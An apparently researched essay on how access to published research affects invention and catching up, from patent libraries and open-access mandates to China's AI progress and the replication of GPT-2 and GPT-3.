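| Teams that had patented together before | 0.6 | 35% |

Small and large firms gained about equally. In a stricter comparison using places whose libraries opened later, only small firms and new firms had a statistically significant gain. So a firm didn't need to be big or well established to benefit.

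The inventors may have needed experience, though. People filing alone for the first time had the smallest increase, which was not significantly different from zero. A "new team" is a new combination of people, so all its members could be experienced inventors. The estimates are too imprecise to establish that beginners gained less than experienced inventors, but they provide little evidence that the libraries turned many outsiders into inventors.

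Furman and colleagues also looked at the words in the patents. More than half of the increase came from patents containing a word new to the region that inventors elsewhere in the country had already used. Patents with words new to American patenting as a whole did not increase. The libraries seem to have helped people build on ideas from other places, rather than reach wholly new ones sooner.

The effect was strongest in chemistry. In a survey by Dietmar Harhoff, inventors in chemistry said reading patents saved them an average of 25 hours, compared with 3 hours for inventors in electrical engineering. A chemical patent usually shows the exact molecule, so a trained chemist knows what to make.

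Even a large and expert company can need this kind of help. Pfizer began looking for a better antibiotic of the same type as erythromycin in 1974. By 1980 it had tested more than 2,000 compounds, run eight human trials and nearly given up. Then its chemists, reading at the Patent Office, came across a molecule with the features they wanted, which the Yugoslav firm Pliva had patented. They modified it slightly, and Pfizer applied for its own patent six months after Pliva's appeared. The drug became Zithromax. Years of failed work had prepared Pfizer to recognize the molecule's value, but it found the molecule through Pliva's patent.

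### Research papers without a paywall

In 2008 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) began requiring free online access to the research it funded. *The Impact of Open Access Mandates on Invention* (Bryan and Ozcan, 2021) reports that the share of NIH-funded articles that were free rose by 50 percentage points, and that patents then cited NIH-funded research 12 to 27 percent more often in their text. Citations to research without NIH funding didn't change, nor did citations to funded research in journals the rule didn't affect. If the whole increase came from the articles that became free, patents cited those articles roughly 24 to 54 percent more often.

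Academic citations didn't change either. Most researchers who write biomedical papers probably had subscriptions through their universities, so the rule gave them little new access. The people who responded to it worked in industry. They had to know enough biology to turn a paper into a patentable invention, but many had evidently not been reading the papers when they had to pay for them.

Bryan and Ozcan's averages cover industry as a whole, but a similar rule at the US Department of Energy provides evidence on which firms respond. From October 2014, its 17 national laboratories had to make their articles free within a year of publication. Probst, Lohmann and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of open access mandates on scientific research and technological development*, followed more than 300,000 articles and found that citations in the body of patents rose by 42 percent. Academic citations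 again didn't change. Patent holders with small portfolios cited the laboratories' work 49 percent more, while the effect on those with large portfolios was indistinguishable from zero.

The 42 percent increase looks too large. The rule raised the share of free articles by only about 17 percentage points. If the newly free articles accounted for the entire increase, patents must have cited them about three and a half times as often as before, far above the NIH figure. Articles in journals that were already free also gained patent citations, though not significantly, so something else may have drawn inventors to the laboratories' work. The finding about small patent holders is more believable because it fits a survey, cited by Probst and colleagues, in which half of small businesses reported difficulty getting research that was useful to them.

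"Small" here means a patent portfolio below the median, so even these firms already knew how to patent. In *Does open access to academic research help small, science-based companies?*, ElSabry and Sumikura (2020) studied drug company patents. They found support for the complaint that journal prices hold small companies back, but found that working with a university could help these companies cope.

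### Cheap German textbooks in wartime

In 1942 the US government seized German-owned copyrights and began licensing American publishers to reprint German science books. Each license lasted six months, after which the government could license the book again, Barbara Biasi and Petra Moser explain in a Cato Institute brief. Prices fell by 25 percent and citations rose by 67 percent, according to a column by the two economists quoted by Boing Boing (2018).

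They followed 283 chemistry and mathematics books, using citations from 1920 to 1970. They compared citations to the same book by English-language authors, who were the most likely to see the reprints, with citations by authors writing in other languages. They also compared the books with Swiss books in the same fields, whose copyrights the government hadn't seized. The Swiss books help rule out the possibility that citations rose only because refugee scientists had brought knowledge of German-language research to the United States.

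A 67 percent rise is a lot for a 25 percent price cut. Besides lowering the price, the reprints may have made books available that American libraries couldn't otherwise buy during the war.

Biasi and Moser (2021), in *Effects of Copyrights on Science*, attribute the increase to lower access costs, which let scientists at less wealthy institutions use the books in new research. The gains were spread widely across the country, but Furman and colleagues note that they were largest in regions where libraries bought the books.

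But the reprints were exact copies, so a scientist had to read German and understand advanced chemistry or mathematics to use one. The program removed the cost of the book but did not provide this education. The scientists who gained therefore already had the absorptive capacity but lacked a library that could afford the books.

All these studies count patents or scientific publications, so their data omit both readers who understood nothing and readers who used an idea without publishing or patenting anything. The studies can show that access helped many people who had skill but little money, but they are much weaker evidence about people with little skill.

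### The First World War

In the fourth case, open knowledge was closed. World War I cut scientists in the Allied countries off from colleagues in Germany and the other Central Powers, and a boycott of scientists from the Central Powers kept them apart into the 1920s. In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) found that after 1914 scientists cited recent foreign work less often and the titles of papers from different countries became less alike.

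War disrupts science in many other ways, so the study compared scientists who had relied on leading research from abroad with scientists who had relied on leading research from home. Both groups lived through the war, but only the first lost its main source of ideas. Those scientists then published fewer papers in top journals, produced less Nobel-nominated work, and introduced fewer of the new scientific terms that later appeared in patents.

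Iaria and colleagues found that the quality of the lost work mattered, with productivity falling twice as much for scientists who had relied on the top 1 percent of research as for those who had relied on the top 3 percent. The most prolific scientists suffered the largest absolute declines, though not necessarily the largest proportional ones, since a scientist who writes ten papers a year has more to lose than one who writes two.

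Still, this is hard to reconcile with the idea that publication mostly reaches people who could have managed without it. The most productive scientists were the most likely to rediscover the missing results themselves, but they didn't make up the loss. The boycott stopped visits and joint conferences as well as journals, though, so some of the decline probably came from losing contact with other scientists rather than access to their papers.

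The cases suggest that skill and access are complements. Opening access most helped trained people whose employers couldn't afford it, and closing access hurt people at the top who had been using it fully.

### What AI laboratories stopped publishing

Machine learning research has also become less open. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and the mix of its training data. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that OpenAI had been wrong to share its research so openly.

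Google changed its publication policy at about the same time. The Washington Post reported in May 2023 that Jeff Dean, who led the company's AI research, had told staff that OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers. From then on, Google would share its discoveries only after turning them into products.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, based on interviews with seven current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind had made its review of research papers stricter. Papers on generative AI that the company considered strategic had to wait six months before publication, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Former staff said the company was most reluctant to release ideas that competitors could exploit, or results that made its Gemini models look bad. A person close to the company replied that it still published hundreds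 of papers a year.

Meta had been the most open of the large American companies, and even released the engineers' logbook for OPT-175B. But when it explained Muse Spark's efficiency in 2026, it gave enough detail for a rival to know which areas to investigate, but not what to change.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may reflect changes in the questions and the list of companies, but in both years many developers kept information about their training data and computing secret. Not every developer followed the trend. DeepSeek described R1's training method in 2025, and the ByteDance team released its code and data.

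No study appears to have measured how this secrecy has affected other researchers. The effect would be hard to isolate because the laboratories became more secretive just as large models became much more expensive to train, and either change could leave a university group further behind. Papers that companies never release also can't be counted. DeepMind's publication delay reportedly applied only to strategic work on generative AI, so an economist might be able to estimate its effect by comparing outside follow-up work in the affected subjects with follow-up work in the others, before and after the delay was introduced.

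### How far the older cases apply to machine learning

The libraries, open-access rules and reprints all gave people complete documents that had been expensive or far away. Most machine learning papers are already free, so removing the remaining paywalls would probably do little.

The laboratories are withholding details, and the best guide to the effect is the patent library study's comparison of chemistry with other fields. Access helped most in chemistry, where a trained reader could learn from the patent exactly what to make. A language model paper that omits the data and the training settings is more like an electrical patent than a chemical one. If the comparison holds, a laboratory could keep publishing hundreds of papers while outsiders get much less from each. But this is only an analogy, and it rests on one survey and one split of the data.

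Machine learning researchers can also recover missing details by experiment, as the ByteDance team did, but that takes specialists and a lot of computing. A wealthy company can instead hire someone who already knows the answer, whereas a French chemist's laboratory could hardly have hired a German in 1916. This secrecy should therefore harm the leading companies less than the war harmed leading scientists. It should do more harm to university groups and small firms, which have the skill to use a full description but can't pay for the experiments or people that would replace it. Similar users gained most from the reprinted books and, apparently, from free access to energy research.

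A six-month delay is a milder restriction than permanent secrecy. In the energy study, patent citations rose even though many journals made readers wait up to a year for a free copy. AI papers typically cite work several years old, so most researchers could tolerate a six-month delay. The delay would matter more to a group trying to match the newest models, which may have been superseded by the time the paper appears.

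Laboratories that publish less may also lose something, because firms that present few papers at conferences seem to learn little there. DeepMind presents far more than a few, but a smaller laboratory that stopped publishing could quickly fall to that level. It would then rely on its competitors' papers, with fewer chances to ask the researchers what they had left out.

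## Which countries can use research published elsewhere?

Countries, like firms, differ in how much they gain from research that anyone can read. A country far behind the leaders has the most to copy, but it may also have the fewest people who know how to copy it. Aghion and Jaravel describe a growth model that Aghion developed with Daron Acemoglu and Fabrizio Zilibotti. The model includes both effects, and a lagging country in it can either catch up or fall further behind.

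### Growth by inventing and by copying

In the model, a country's productivity grows when it invents something new and when it copies something from the leaders:

A(next year) − A = n(s − 1)A + c(F − A)

- A is the country's average productivity this year.
- F is productivity at the world frontier.
- n is how intensively the country invents, which one can read as the share of its economy that gets a new invention in a year.
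- s is the factor by which an invention multiplies productivity, so 1.1 means a 10 percent improvement.
- c is how intensively the country copies, or the share of its gap to the frontier that it closes in a year.

Dividing by A gives the growth rate:

growth = n(s − 1) + c(F/A − 1)

At the frontier, F/A is 1, so the second term is zero and a country can grow only by inventing. Published research matters mainly through the second term. A discovery in the leading country raises F and gives other countries more to copy, but how much a country gains depends on c, and a country must do its own research to raise c, as firms must in Cohen and Levinthal's model.

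Suppose the frontier stands at 100 and grows by 2 percent a year, and every country gains 0.5 percent a year from its own inventions (n = 0.05 and s = 1.1).

| | Near country | Far country | Far country with more skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Share of the gap closed in a year | 3% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Gain from copying | 1.5 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| Gain from inventing | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
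| Growth | 3.5% | 1.4% | 5% |

The far country has almost twice as much to copy as the near one, but it copies so slowly that it falls further behind. With a little more skill, it could copy about 0.17 percent of the gap each year, which would be enough to keep pace with the frontier. At 0.5 percent, it would grow faster than the near country.

If the far country's c stayed at 0.1 percent, the gap would widen relative to the country's own productivity, and copying would add more to its growth, until it grew as fast as the frontier. Its productivity would then stay at one sixteenth of the frontier's level, while the near country's would settle at two thirds. So a country that copies at a steady rate ends up growing as fast as the leaders, though it may stay much poorer.

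But c may fall as the gap widens. In a model by Peter Howitt and David Mayer-Foulkes, the further behind a country is, the more skilled workers it needs to catch up. If this kept the gain from copying at 0.9 percent a year however large the gap became, the far country would keep growing at 1.4 percent. After a century, its productivity would fall from 10 percent of the frontier's to about 5.5 percent. In other models, a shortage of credit leads to a similar result.

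Aghion and Jaravel doubt that markets will correct this. Where absorptive capacity is very low, more outside knowledge may give companies no extra reason to build that capacity. Skilled people also tend to move to places that already have many of them. Aghion and colleagues found that research education did more for growth in US states near the productivity frontier, while two-year colleges did more in states further behind. Migration of skilled workers to the more advanced states accounted for nearly 40 percent of the total effect.

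### Research spending and catching up

In *Mapping the Two Faces of R&D*, Griffith, Redding and Van Reenen (2000) tested whether research helps countries copy others, using data on 13 manufacturing industries in 12 mostly rich countries from 1970 to 1992. For each industry and year, they treated the country with the highest total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labor and capital) as the frontier. They measured whether industries further behind the frontier grew faster, and whether they caught up faster when companies spent more on research.

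Their preferred estimates imply that

effect of research on growth = 0.418 + 1.022 × ln(F/A)

The effect is the rise in annual productivity growth, in percentage points, when research spending rises by 1 percent of the industry's output. At the frontier, the logarithm is zero, so the effect is 0.42 points. The effect is 0.65 points for an industry with 80 percent of the frontier's productivity and 1.13 points for one with half. In that last industry, nearly two thirds of the benefit of research comes from faster catching up.

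Some industries also caught up without much research. The same estimates imply that an industry at half the frontier's productivity would grow about 4.7 percentage points a year faster than if it were at the frontier, even if it did no research. But when Griffith and colleagues added a measure of higher education, the estimated catch-up without research shrank by about two thirds and was no longer statistically significant. Better-educated countries caught up faster. Imports from the leading country had a smaller and less certain effect.

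Errors in the data could be mistaken for catching up. If statisticians understate an industry's productivity one year and get it right the next, the industry will seem to start far behind and then grow quickly. Griffith and colleagues tried to remove such errors by using the productivity gap from a year earlier as an instrumental variable, and the basic catch-up estimate got slightly larger. The final version of the study, *Mapping the Two Faces of R&D* (2004), reached the same conclusions about research and education.

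This is better evidence for absorptive capacity than the 1989 regressions on research budgets, because it measures what happened after the spending. But it doesn't record whose research anyone used, and it covers only countries that already had good universities and plenty of engineers. It therefore can't show what happens to countries with the least capacity, which can fall behind permanently in the growth model. Copying took time even for countries with high capacity. When Britain gave the United States its plans for the jet engine during the Second World War, the Americans needed ten months to redraw them to suit American practice.

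### How quickly China caught up in AI

China has gained more on the United States in AI than any other country has. One measure comes from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In May 2023, the best American model scored over 1,300 and the best Chinese model under 1,000, according to Fortune (2026). CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment* reports that DeepSeek-R1 came within 0.4 percent of the leading American model in February 2025, and that in March 2026 the best American model scored 1,503 and the best Chinese model 1,464, a gap of 2.7 percent.

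Converting the scores into expected votes is more informative than comparing them as percentages, because the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. A lead of 300 points means voters should prefer the stronger model about 85 percent of the time, and a lead of 39 points means about 56 percent.

In late 2026 the best Chinese open-weight models were still some months behind the American leaders, which also had stronger models that they hadn't released. That gap is small, given that China had no comparable model in early 2023. But Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report*, a yearly survey of the field, went too far in concluding that the gap "has effectively closed". Arena measures which answers people like, and many voters ask questions that both models handle well.

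### How much China draws on foreign research

The best current evidence on China's use of foreign AI knowledge comes from patents. Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Patents in the United States and China*, used a language model to identify AI patents in both countries and then calculated

reliance on US patents = (citations to US patents / number of US patents) ÷ (citations to Chinese patents / number of Chinese patents)

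A value of 1 means Chinese inventors cite American and Chinese patents equally often, after adjusting for how many of each there are to cite. Fang and colleagues also calculated the reverse ratio for American inventors.

Both ratios have risen since about 2005, so the two countries' inventors now use more of each other's work despite the political tension. But Chinese AI patents rely on American patents more than other Chinese patents do, while American AI patents rely on Chinese patents less than other American patents do. This imbalance is largest in algorithms and data and smaller in hardware.

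The raw citation counts in the research chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) seem to contradict this, but they are a weaker guide to reliance than Fang and colleagues' ratio. The report finds that American filings often cite Chinese AI patents, while Chinese filings cite American ones far less. However, American filings tend to list more earlier patents because US applicants must disclose the relevant ones they know about. Fang and colleagues largely remove this difference by comparing each country's foreign citations with its domestic ones.

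In their ratio, an American patent is one that the US patent office granted. The companies with the most AI patents there include Samsung, Canon and Sony, so some of the knowledge counted as American is Korean or Japanese. Citations between patents are also only indirect evidence about the use of research papers.

China now contributes a great deal of published research itself. Of the 100 most-cited AI publications of 2021, 64 had an author in the United States and 33 had one in China. For 2024, the numbers were 46 and 41. In the growth model, a country this close to the frontier has little left to copy, so more of its growth has to come from inventing.

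### Where Chinese researchers trained

DeepSeek's staffing suggests that Chinese laboratories do not depend on people who have worked abroad. In 2025 Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of the researchers who wrote DeepSeek's papers. More than half had studied and worked only in China, and about a quarter had been at an American institution at some point.

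China also educates many of the researchers other countries employ. The think tank MacroPolo found that close to half of the top group of authors at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2022 had taken their first degree in China, up from less than a third in 2019. Many of them then moved to the United States.

These figures count against the idea that China caught up mainly by bringing people home from American companies, but they don't show that its researchers learned from papers alone. A student who never left China may have had a professor who trained at Stanford. Microsoft has run a research laboratory in Beijing since 1998, and some of its former staff later took senior posts at Alibaba and Baidu. The quarter of DeepSeek's authors with American experience is also a large group who could explain American practice to their colleagues, as Cohen and Levinthal's gatekeepers do.

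### What published papers can explain

Chinese laboratories started from published papers. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, comes from a 2017 paper by Google researchers. DeepSeek's first large language model closely followed Meta's published design for Llama.

The timing makes it harder to attribute the rest to papers. All of the narrowing on Arena came after OpenAI and Google became more secretive in early 2023. If Chinese laboratories had depended mainly on the latest papers from the leading American companies, they should have started to fall behind.

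Papers could have played a larger role for at least two reasons. Older papers may take years to absorb, so some of the progress after 2023 could come from research American companies published before then. Universities, Meta and the Chinese laboratories also kept publishing. Both points are reasonable, but they imply that a broad open literature helped, rather than any recent disclosure by the leading companies.

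Open weights also helped, because a laboratory that downloads a trained model can start from it instead of paying to train its own, and can examine its design in detail. At first the important open models came from Meta. By 2025 Chinese groups could use Chinese ones, as the ByteDance team did when it started from Alibaba's Qwen.

A company can also use distillation, which means sending a rival's stronger model many thousands of questions and training its own model to give similar answers. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek doing this with its models, and Anthropic made similar accusations against three Chinese companies in 2026. Distillation takes less prior related knowledge than rebuilding a method from a paper, because engineers can copy what a model does without understanding how its makers achieved it. It also fits the timing, since it works even when the leader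 publishes nothing. But distillation alone is unlikely to put a country in front, because it requires a better model to copy.

Public data are not enough to determine how much each of these channels contributed to China's gains, and the channels overlap. For example, a researcher who understands the literature will get more out of a downloaded model and will know which questions to send to a rival's model. At most, the timing suggests that early papers were necessary and that recent papers from the American leaders explain little of the gains.

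### Countries that read the same papers

Indian and European researchers have had the same papers as Chinese ones. Stanford HAI's figures show how different the results have been.

| | Share of AI publications, 2024 | Share of AI patents granted, 2024 | Notable models, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 17.8% | 74.2% | 30 |
| Europe | 11.1% | 3.0% | 2 |
| India | 7.6% | 0.4% | not listed |
| United States | 7.3% | 12.1% | 50 |

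The publication shares are rough because 39 percent of the papers had no known country, and the list of notable models depends on the judgment of the research group Epoch AI. But these problems can't explain differences this large. India published slightly more AI papers than the United States, but it isn't among the seven places for which the index gives a number of models.

Stanford HAI counts 50,460 Indian AI authors and inventors, the most of any country outside the United States in data that exclude China. But only 19 percent of them have a doctorate, compared with 42 percent in the United States. In 2025, more of these people left India than moved there. This is the migration that Aghion and Jaravel describe, in which skilled people leave for places that already have many of them. It may be weakening, because the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has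 fallen by 89 percent since 2017, and by 80 percent in the last year alone.

Europe is harder to explain by skill alone. European papers received 19.5 percent of all citations to AI publications in 2024, almost as much as Chinese papers and well above the 12.6 percent for American papers. Switzerland has more AI authors and inventors per person than any other country in the data. Europeans can evidently understand the research. The main things they lack are large companies that turn it into leading models and the computing to train those models. The United States has 5,427 data centers, more than ten times as many as any other country. In Zahra and George's terms, Europe has plenty of potential capacity but little realized capacity.

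American totals also reflect some European skill. Britain is credited with one notable model in 2025 and Google with 12, although Google DeepMind is headquartered in London.

South Korea shows that a smaller country can do better. It produced five notable models in 2025, more than all of Europe, and had more AI patents per person than any other country in 2024.

### Europe's AI patents

*Owning the Intelligence* (Santarlasci, Rungi and colleagues, 2025) examines Europe's position more closely by linking AI patents from 2010 to 2023 to the companies and institutions that applied for them. Chinese applicants had 220,463 patents, American applicants 80,371, South Korean applicants 38,054, Japanese applicants 36,436, and applicants from the entire European Union 16,689.

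The EU had more patenting organizations than Japan (2,693 compared with 2,092), but they held about 6 patents each on average, compared with about 17 in Japan. Germany accounted for 42 percent of the European total.

These totals depend heavily on what counts as AI. Fang and colleagues used a broader definition and counted by patent office rather than by applicant. They found about three times as many Chinese AI patents and about eight times as many American ones over the same years. European law also restricts patents on software as such, which may lower Europe's count. Santarlasci and colleagues found some signs that European patents were of relatively high quality.

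They also asked what makes inventors in one country cite AI patents from another. They used a gravity model, which economists designed to predict trade between two countries from their sizes and the distance between them. A country with 1 percent more AI patenting exchanged about 0.7 percent more citations. Distance and culture mattered less once the model included how much each country patented and how similar the two countries' technologies were. After these adjustments, shared EU membership made no significant difference.

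Part of the 0.7 percent is automatic, because a country with more patents has more documents that can cite others or be cited, so the figure doesn't purely measure ability to learn. The more useful finding is that sharing a market and letting researchers move freely hasn't made EU members noticeably better at using one another's AI inventions.

### Can a rival copy complex technology?

Scholars of international security disagree about how much a rising power can gain from other countries' knowledge. In a 2019 article, *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli used absorptive capacity to argue that advanced weapons have become much harder to copy. Germany quickly built battleships to match Britain's *Dreadnought* before the First World War, but a century later China struggled to match the American F-22 stealth fighter, despite extensive cyber espionage. A modern fighter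 has so many interacting parts that a country needs its own advanced industrial and scientific base to copy one. Much of the necessary knowledge is tacit and spread across large organizations, so stolen blueprints leave most of it out.

Language models don't fit this pattern well, because code is much easier to copy and test than hardware such as the laser Collins studied. China went from far behind to a few months behind in about three years, while the leading American companies were hiding their methods.

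Gilli and Gilli can reasonably answer that copying is hard for countries without the right base, and that China had one in AI, with excellent universities, large technology companies and thousands of experienced engineers. Their argument also fits the hardware. TSMC, a single company in Taiwan, makes almost all of the leading AI chips, and even the United States depends on it, although there is a large published literature on chipmaking. So their theory seems right about chips but too pessimistic about models, at least for a country as well prepared as China.

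In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that a technology with uses throughout the economy, such as electricity or computing, makes a country powerful only when it spreads widely. He therefore thinks the race to the frontier is the wrong thing to watch. Spreading it takes many ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to local needs. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemistry, but the United States rose faster because it trained many mechanical engineers and spread machine tools across its industries. Ding has argued that China is much better at producing new technology than at spreading it, so its best laboratories make it look stronger than it is.

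The patent data partly support Ding's argument. Fang and colleagues measured the share of AI patenting that takes place outside the ten cities or regions that led at the start. At the end of the period, this share was only about 26 percent in China, compared with nearly 50 percent in the United States. But the Chinese share had roughly doubled, while the American share had barely changed since 2010. Private Chinese companies were also slightly more likely to cite AI patents from universities, institutes and state-owned companies than from other private companies, which suggests that knowledge moves between sectors. China also installs more industrial robots than the United States, according to Fortune. None of this measures how many ordinary companies use AI well, which matters most for Ding's argument.

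A more serious objection is that a lead in the most advanced AI could matter before AI is widely used. If the best models speed up AI research, or find weaknesses in an opponent's computers that other models miss, a country could gain a large advantage while most of its companies were still learning to use older systems. Ding's historical cases involve technologies that took decades to change an economy and did little to speed up their own development.

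If Ding is right about economic power, the country with the most engineers able to adapt a published method gains the most from it, even if another country invented the method or has the best laboratory. An American company that withholds a paper to slow down DeepSeek may therefore do more harm to the thousands of American firms that would have used the method than to DeepSeek.

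## Who reproduced GPT-2, GPT-3 and DeepSeek-R1 after they were described?

For a few famous language models, the record, unlike national totals, is detailed enough to trace which organizations managed to imitate a result after it was announced. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019, GPT-3 in 2020 and the reasoning model o1 in 2024, and DeepSeek followed with R1 in 2025. Each time, the developer disclosed only part of what it knew.

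### GPT-2 and the two students

GPT-2 wrote unusually coherent text, and OpenAI worried that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. In February 2019 the company published a paper and a small version of the model with 117 million parameters. It withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, the dataset and the training code. OpenAI acknowledged in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that some researchers could reproduce the work, but it expected few to do so at first.

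Six months after OpenAI described GPT-2, two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, put their own 1.5-billion-parameter version online. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues stressed that neither student had worked on language models before, and concluded that a great many other people could do the same.

The students relied heavily on other people's work, above all on Grover, a similar model that generates fake news articles. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had finished Grover in late May. At first, other researchers could get the largest version only by emailing the lead author, but the training code was published. The students adapted this code and left its settings mostly unchanged. Like OpenAI, they built their dataset from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. To collect the pages, they used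 an existing archive of Reddit posts and modified someone else's scraping code. OpenAI had explained little about how it cleaned the text, so the students made up their own rules.

They also needed computing, and Google gave them about $500,000 worth for free, according to Shevlane's *Artefacts of Intelligence*, a thesis that draws on 42 interviews. Their application through Google's website had failed, but someone at Brown knew the head of the program, and Google wanted research that showed off its AI chips. The students trained ten models, changing something each time, and the first was the best. A single run cost about $50,000 at list prices, though Gokaslan thought a patient group could do it for less than $10,000. Their model predicted text slightly less well than the full GPT-2 but better than the next size down.

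A less successful attempt suggests how much the Grover code helped. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, did most of his work in April and May, before that code was widely available. He estimated in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (Leahy, 2019) that he spent 200 hours on the project, much of it learning Google's software from scratch. Google also gave him free computing, which he valued at about $43,000. OpenAI's paper didn't explain how the learning rate changed during training or how the company had joined texts together, so he guessed. His model was much weaker than GPT-2. Grover's lead author, Rowan Zellers, told Shevlane that Leahy had got nearly everything right, but had used too little data and probably some wrong settings.

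The two projects differed in other ways, including how much computing they used. But the Brown students' first run was their best, so their nine extra runs can't explain why they did better. A more likely reason is that they started from settings that already worked.

Leahy thought that most people who had studied AI as undergraduates could have done what he did. That group is much larger than the staff of the leading laboratories, but still a small and specialized part of the population.

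Other groups had replicated GPT-2 before the students did. In August 2019 OpenAI said it had spoken to more than five groups that had done so, at a time when nobody had publicly released a full-sized copy. Some developers, including the company Hugging Face, chose to follow OpenAI's release schedule. Counting public releases at that time would therefore have missed every group outside OpenAI that could build the model.

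Once a few groups had reproduced GPT-2, later groups had less work to do. Four years later, people were still downloading the students' dataset nearly 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023). Willison's *28th May 2024* (2024) describes free code by the engineer Andrej Karpathy that trains the smallest GPT-2 in 90 minutes for $20. The full model is about twelve times larger and would cost considerably more to train, but newcomers no longer have to guess the settings.

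### GPT-3 and the price of a large run

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI described it in a paper in May 2020 and let customers use it over the internet, but did not release the weights or the training software.

Ben Cottier's study for Rethink Priorities, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, uses nine models, including GPT-3, to trace what happened over the next two and a half years. He counted a model as a replication only if a group trained it from scratch with the same architecture and its benchmark scores came within 2 percent of the original's.

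DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, by December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. Meta was the first to succeed in copying GPT-3 itself, with OPT-175B in May 2022, 23 months after the paper. Cottier knew of only one other explicit attempt, by EleutherAI, an independent research collective. EleutherAI got as far as a 20-billion-parameter model, which used a little under a third of GPT-3's computation.

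He was 85 percent confident that every publicly known model of this kind in those two years came either from a company that specialized in machine learning research and had more than $10 million in capital, or from a partnership between such a company and a university or state body. In one such partnership, Hugging Face led the work on BLOOM, an open model, and French research agencies supplied about €3 million of computing.

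His cost estimates help explain why. The ranges are 90 percent intervals.

| | GPT-3 (2020) | OPT-175B (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All computing, including tests and failed runs | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

The final run became about seven times cheaper in two years, mainly because of better chips. The replications of GPT-2 had also improved the software, which made GPT-3 easier to replicate. Nvidia trained an enlarged GPT-2 in 2019 and published the code, and Meta, EleutherAI and the BLOOM team all used later versions of that code for their own models.

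Cottier ranked access to computing as the biggest obstacle, followed by expertise. Data was much cheaper, and most of the necessary ideas were public. He thought a team needed at least two years of combined experience training and debugging models with billions of parameters, such as four people with six months each. About 40 percent of a typical team worked on infrastructure, the software and machines that keep a large training run going.

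To some extent, a group could make up for a lack of skill with money. A very good team wastes little computing on failed runs, keeps its chips busy and has its own cluster, so it doesn't pay cloud prices. Cottier estimated that a group with a total computing budget of about $2 million could have replicated GPT-3 only with the people and hardware of the top three to seven laboratories, while four people with two years of combined experience could have done it with about $10 million, because they could afford more mistakes. The 90 percent intervals for the two budgets, $0.5–5 million and $3–30 million, overlap, so the boundary between them is uncertain. His calculation also relied on a simple model in which a team's efficiency rises steadily with its experience, which was only roughly true of the real projects.

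Using a finished model took much less talent and resources than reproducing one. Cottier thought one excellent computer science graduate who had taken a course in language processing could get BLOOM running in three months. A day's computing would then cost about $240 and produce 150 million words. He estimated that hundreds to thousands of people had the talent and resources to run such a model themselves.

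The 23 months and the short list of successful groups are poor measures of who could copy GPT-3, because hardly anyone tried. DeepMind could evidently have built a replica in 2020 but had no reason to copy a competitor's model when it could build a better one. Cottier estimates that it then waited nine months longer than necessary to publish its Gopher paper, so for much of that time outsiders couldn't have known what it could do. EleutherAI may have stopped at 20 billion parameters because it lacked the skill to go further, but it may also have lacked computing power or preferred to do something else.

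### What an announcement gives away

DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computing power to build a model like GPT-3. Cottier thinks they had not realized how useful such models would be or how predictably they would improve as they got larger. In Cohen and Levinthal's terms, the two laboratories could assimilate and apply the knowledge but had not fully recognized its value.

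DeepMind was already scaling up language models before GPT-3, according to Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher there. He said colleagues began soon after he arrived in October 2019, and that GPT-3 gave the organization an extra push. Google seems to have been less attentive and took about 18 months to overtake GPT-3.

For a laboratory in this position, news that something works can be more useful than an explanation of how. Suppose a laboratory could spend $10 million on a model that would be worth $30 million if it succeeded. If its managers put the chance of success at 20 percent, they expect to lose $4 million (0.2 × 30 − 10) and don't start. If a competitor then demonstrates such a model and they raise their estimate to 90 percent, they expect to gain $17 million (0.9 × 30 − 10), even though they have learned nothing about how to build it.

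An inexperienced group gets the same news but can't do as much with it. If its chance of success rises from 2 percent to 10 percent, it would still expect to lose $7 million. So even a bare announcement benefits organizations unequally, and those that already have everything else they need gain the most.

According to Shevlane, OpenAI staff discussed before publication whether the GPT-3 paper would speed up the whole field, and they delayed it for some months. Some researchers who worried about the risks of AI thought the paper was more dangerous than the model, because it showed what scale could do. Cottier named publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the most important factor in speeding up its imitators. Much of that publicity came after the paper, when people with early access began posting examples on Twitter. Withholding a model can also draw attention to it. Leahy told Shevlane that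 OpenAI's secrecy had made GPT-2 seem mysterious, and that this made him keener to build it.

Cottier estimated that if OpenAI hadn't published the GPT-3 paper and the research on scaling behind it, another organization would have taken about six months to reach either result, with a 90 percent interval of 1 to 18 months.

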